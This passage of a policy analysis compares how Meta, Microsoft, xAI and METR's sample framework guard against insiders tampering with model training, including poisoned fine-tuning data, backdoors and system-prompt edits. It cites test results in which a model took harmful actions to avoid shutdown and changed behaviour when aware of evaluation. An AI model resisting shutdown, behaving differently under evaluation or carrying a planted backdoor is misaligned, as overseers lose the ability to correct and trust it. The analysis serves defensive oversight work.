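xAI says it adopted its standards "based on" SP 800-171. This describes where the standards came from, but it doesn't mean that xAI meets every requirement or that an assessor has confirmed it. xAI also refers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, which it says it evaluates in annual reviews, but it doesn't say that it complies with them.

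A rule in a cited standard also has to work in practice. xAI said that it already had a review process for prompt changes in May 2025 and that an employee got around it. Citing a standard that requires review would not have revealed this weakness, but an audit might have if it had covered the prompt.

The standards the two companies cite justify a more generous answer to the fourth question, on changes by authorised staff. For both companies, "no" could become "possibly, for code and system settings". The standards provide much less support for training data and reward signals, and the companies' security sections don't cite the one NIST document that deals with both.

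Both companies could settle most of the uncertainty by stating, in a few sentences, whether the cited standards apply to the systems that train their models, whether edits to data and graders count as controlled changes, and whether someone other than the person making a change must approve it. Amazon's two-person rule for code check-ins shows that a company can publish this kind of statement.

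## What model reports and outside reviews show about practice

Outside reviews and companies' reports on particular models might show whether people follow the rules in practice, which neither a framework nor a cited standard shows.

Most of this evidence concerns dangerous capabilities. Amazon's evaluations of Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite, for instance, apply the capability thresholds in its framework. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, is more than 150 pages long, with about half a page on security. In June, Meta published the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* on a version that coordinates several agents at once, and in July it reported on Muse Spark 1.1.

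Microsoft described its security practice in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which contains its answers to a questionnaire that Amazon also answered. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is sample text for an imaginary developer, provides a useful contrast to both companies.

| Question | Meta's Muse Spark reports | Microsoft's questionnaire | METR's sample text |
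|---|---|---|---|
| Are insiders named? | Not in the security section | Yes, with a dedicated team | Yes, both people and AI systems |
| Is modification named? | Yes: "tampering" | Not in the security answers | Yes: "sabotage to model training and use" |
| Is anything protected besides weights? | Not in the security section | "Other relevant elements", development systems | Training data, data pipelines, code |
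| Are changes by authorised staff controlled? | Limits on who can write weights | Tracking of system settings | Approval of data changes by several people, at higher risk levels |
| Is there a check on the finished model or on executives? | Tests against a behaviour specification, sign-off after review by legal and compliance staff | Independent testers for high-risk models, anonymous reporting | Outside evaluators, outside checks of insider measures |

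Microsoft describes its defences against insiders in more detail than Meta does but is less clear about changes to the model. Of the three texts, only METR's connects these two subjects.

### Five measures for Meta's weights

Meta's framework promises that its model reports will give an overview of weight security and of practices against internal threats. The April report lists five measures:

- a central inventory of weights, with a process for finding copies that nobody registered
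- a sensitivity score for each checkpoint, with stricter controls for higher scores
- limits on who can read and write weights
- continuous monitoring for unauthorised access, tampering or theft, with tools for investigating and containing incidents
- intelligence work on likely attackers

Meta's framework left open when protection of model weights begins. The company's inventory tracks weights from a model's "inception" until after its release, so the protection apparently begins with training and not shortly before launch.

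The reference to write access is also new. People who test a model need to read its weights but not change them, so Meta can guard against tampering by withholding write access from many people who need read access.

Meta also keeps a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark, without alignment training, which it uses to measure dangerous abilities. An insider who deployed that version would remove the model's trained refusals without training anything. A reliable inventory makes such a swap harder, but Meta's list doesn't include comparing the deployed model with a fingerprint of the approved one.

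Meta doesn't explain which factors determine the sensitivity score. If the score depends mostly on capability, early checkpoints will get low scores and weaker controls, even though all later training builds on them.

None of this would stop the engineer who edits post-training data, because the inventory would record the checkpoint trained on the edited data as legitimate. Meta's five measures include no controls on changes to data, training code or graders.

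The security section doesn't mention employees either, despite the promise in the framework. "Unauthorized access" could include access by staff, but Meta doesn't describe any practice directed at them. In July, Meta wrote two sentences about security, saying that the same measures continued. By then it had opened the model to outside developers, so any planted behaviour would reach more products.

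### Meta's tests assume an outsider

Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its April tests because it assumed that the attacker was "a user without access to model weights". This assumption is sensible for customers, who can't retrain a model that only Meta runs, but some of Meta's own staff can retrain it. A test of how little fine-tuning it takes to undo Muse Spark's refusals would have shown how much those refusals depend on the staff with that access.

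Meta ran many of its tests on the model with a short, fixed system prompt. It also tested Meta AI, its public assistant, with the product's prompt, tools and filters. The results differ considerably. On Meta's internal sycophancy test, the model alone gave sycophantic answers 62.9% of the time, compared with 50.1% for Meta AI in its "Thinking" mode. The model alone refused 11% of harmless chat questions about cybersecurity, while Meta AI in its default mode refused 30.3%.

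The layers around a model can therefore change its behaviour a great deal while the weights stay the same. Meta warns that it may update these layers often, so its results for Meta AI hold only for the period around launch. None of the five security measures covers these layers. Meta does automatically monitor live traffic for signs that safety has worsened, which might catch a sudden, broad change like the one that affected Grok in July 2025.

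One of Meta's tests for loss of control comes closer to testing for secret loyalties. Meta examined whether Muse Spark could pursue a hidden objective alongside its main task, and found that it struggled to do so without doing the main task noticeably worse. This is mildly reassuring about the flexible, scheming kind of loyalty that worries Davidson and colleagues. It is less relevant to the engineer's model, which has no second task because praising her politician is part of an ordinary answer.

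Meta accepts that such tests can't rule out a model sophisticated enough to make the whole evaluation look credible. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Muse Spark showed more awareness of being evaluated than any model it had tested before. Meta followed this up and found evidence that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. A narrow planted preference could go undetected in the same tests even if the model never realised it was being tested.

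The July report also shows how quickly a model's tendencies can change. The Agentic Misalignment test gives an AI agent opportunities to do harm, for instance to avoid being shut down. According to Meta's two reports, which are about ten weeks apart, Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases and Muse Spark 1.1 in 1.1%. If new training caused the drop, a change in data, rewards or settings nearly eliminated the behaviour. People who can make such a change could also add a behaviour, and the test score doesn't show who approved their work.

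According to the April report, Meta's two responsible officers, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, were the main decision-makers on Muse Spark's risk level. They regularly consulted the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams, and the review ended with a formal sign-off. This process involved more people than the framework's approval rules require. Meta doesn't say whether any of these teams could have refused approval.

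### Microsoft's testers start inside

Unlike Amazon, Microsoft answered the questionnaire's security questions one by one. Microsoft has a dedicated insider threat team and considers insiders when it analyses how someone might attack a new system. It also says that all red team operations "assume insider access".

Microsoft's testers start from an insider's position, which is part of a good test of training integrity. But the company's framework describes them only as trying to steal weights, not to alter a dataset.

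Several of the other controls would hinder tampering with a live service. Microsoft separates development from production, so an employee experimenting with a new version shouldn't be able to change the version that customers use. It grants access only when someone needs it and uses software to track changes to system settings. These controls would make edits like the ones to Grok's prompt harder, if Microsoft treats prompts as part of production. Microsoft also describes encrypting weights and "other relevant elements" as a protection against theft.

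Microsoft's strictest access rule protects test results. The company's AI Red Team, which is independent of the product teams, stores its results in an environment where every operation needs a separate access request. This would make it difficult for an engineer to hide a bad result.

Microsoft describes no such rule for datasets. Depending on the product, teams may have to assess whether their data is suitable, inclusive and representative of its intended uses. The engineer's own team would make that assessment and would look for poor quality or accidental bias. Unless Microsoft designates her model as high risk, the team that developed it will generally also do the manual red teaming, although others review this work before launch.

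The questionnaire's wording closely follows the White House commitments of 2023, and none of its security questions covers who must approve a change to a dataset. A company can therefore answer all of these questions fully without discussing training integrity.

### What outside reviewers count and test

METR's comparison of twelve frameworks covers nine elements, from capability thresholds to plans for updating the policy. For each element, METR quotes the relevant passages and counts the frameworks that contain it. It doesn't grade how well each framework covers the element, so Meta's 2025 framework, which has three table cells on weight security, counts the same as Amazon's, which has a three-page appendix.

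METR notes that security risks can come from insiders, but its definition of weight security covers only unauthorised access. Of the eleven frameworks that meet this definition, at least five contain no commitment to protect weights from modification (Magic's, G42's, Microsoft's, xAI's August 2025 version and Meta's first version).

METR quotes for comparison two passages that define security threats differently. The security commitment in the EU's Code of Practice concerns "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft", while California's SB 53 refers to "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". A reviewer who used the Californian wording would have to treat tampering and theft as separate threats, and would count fewer frameworks as adequate. A good rating from a reviewer who asks only about access is weak evidence of training integrity.

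Other outsiders test the models themselves. *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, reports how the model did on hacking challenges of different lengths. Muse Spark solved four of six hard or expert-level challenges at least once when each involved a single, well-defined step, but it could not complete a full attack from beginning to end. Irregular concluded that its results were consistent with Meta's own assessment. This helps confirm Meta's cyber tests, but a model with a planted political preference could have produced the same scores.

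Microsoft's outside audits are more relevant, because auditors examine how a company works as well as what it makes. Microsoft says that third parties assess its products against SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) and ISO/IEC 27017 (cloud services). In early 2025 it also obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat.

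The last of these certificates means that an independent body examined how Microsoft manages the risks of developing and running two AI products. The body may have looked at how Microsoft approves changes, but Microsoft doesn't say whether the examination covered the training of the underlying models. As Meta and Microsoft describe them, none of these outside tests and audits checked whether an employee could alter a training run unnoticed.

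### A sample framework that covers changes

METR based its sample framework mainly on the EU Code and added material from SB 53 in November 2025. In that version, METR says it doesn't believe the text is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. Even so, the sample goes further on training integrity than the frameworks of Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

The protections for weights in the August version are mostly familiar. The developer tracks every copy, prevents copying to unmanaged devices, and protects weights in storage, in transit and in use. METR also lists measures against insiders, both human and AI, partly to reduce the risk of "sabotage to model training and use".

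The most useful commitment for the engineer's case requires "multi-party human approval" for any change to training datasets or to the systems that collect the data. She could no longer add her conversations on her own. Because the approval has to come from people, she couldn't get it from an AI assistant she controls.

Other provisions would give people a chance to find what she had done:

- The developer reviews training data for signs of poisoning or tampering. xAI's framework of June 2026 also mentions reviews of training data, but not for this purpose.
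- Evaluators receive relevant training data as well as the model. Lamerton and Roger found that data revealed far more than conversation did.
- The developer publishes its system prompt and a specification of how the model should behave.

METR also has the developer promise not to train or prompt a model to "surreptitiously influence user opinions". Unlike Microsoft's and xAI's descriptions of manipulation, this wording covers manipulation by the developer itself. An executive who ordered a hidden political slant would break a public promise, even if no one called the change unauthorised.

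One weakness of METR's sample is that it lists the approval rule among measures a developer will adopt when its models reach higher levels of risk. A company that copied the text could therefore let a single person edit its data until then, and those edits might remain in later models.

The trigger for strong security also reflects concern about theft. In the November version, the developer applies at least RAND's SL3 to any model that is at least as capable as every model available for download. This makes sense for protecting weights, because nobody needs to steal a model when a better one is free. But a company with a weaker model could fall outside the rule, however many users it had. In the summary of the same version, METR sets a much lower threshold, which requires a model to be at least as capable as only one downloadable model and would cover nearly every commercial model.

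Much of the text on sabotage also assumes that the saboteur is an AI. The developer logs and oversees changes to code and data to limit what AI systems can do unsupervised, and periodically scans the code and data for sabotage. In one scenario, an AI that automates a company's research plants backdoors in the models the company sells. Yet the real case METR cites in a footnote to that scenario involved the human intern who tried to sabotage a training run. Logs and scans would also work against people if the developer applied them to every account.

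### Checking data batch by batch

A second approver still needs a practical way to examine a large dataset. In a footnote to the approval rule, METR quotes a procedure from Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. It applies to every batch of data used in the fine-tuning that does most to shape a model's final behaviour:

1. A person reads a random sample and investigates anything odd.
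2. A language model reviews a sample as well.
3. A language model searches the data for words or simple patterns associated with known kinds of backdoor.
4. A record that nobody can alter confirms that the data used in training is the data that was inspected.

Sampling each batch separately makes rare examples much easier to find. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would probably miss 250 poisoned ones spread among a million. If the same 250 arrive in a batch of 100,000, a sample of 1,000 from that batch has about a 92% chance of including at least one. If the engineer submits them on their own, every conversation the reader picks will be one of hers. The fourth step then stops her from swapping the file after the inspection.

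The reader must still recognise the problem, and a search for known patterns may not flag it. But someone who reads twenty of the engineer's conversations in a row has a good chance of noticing that they all favour the same person.

The procedure would also produce evidence that a company could publish. In each model report, Meta or Microsoft could state how many batches of fine-tuning data staff inspected and how many they rejected, without revealing their contents.
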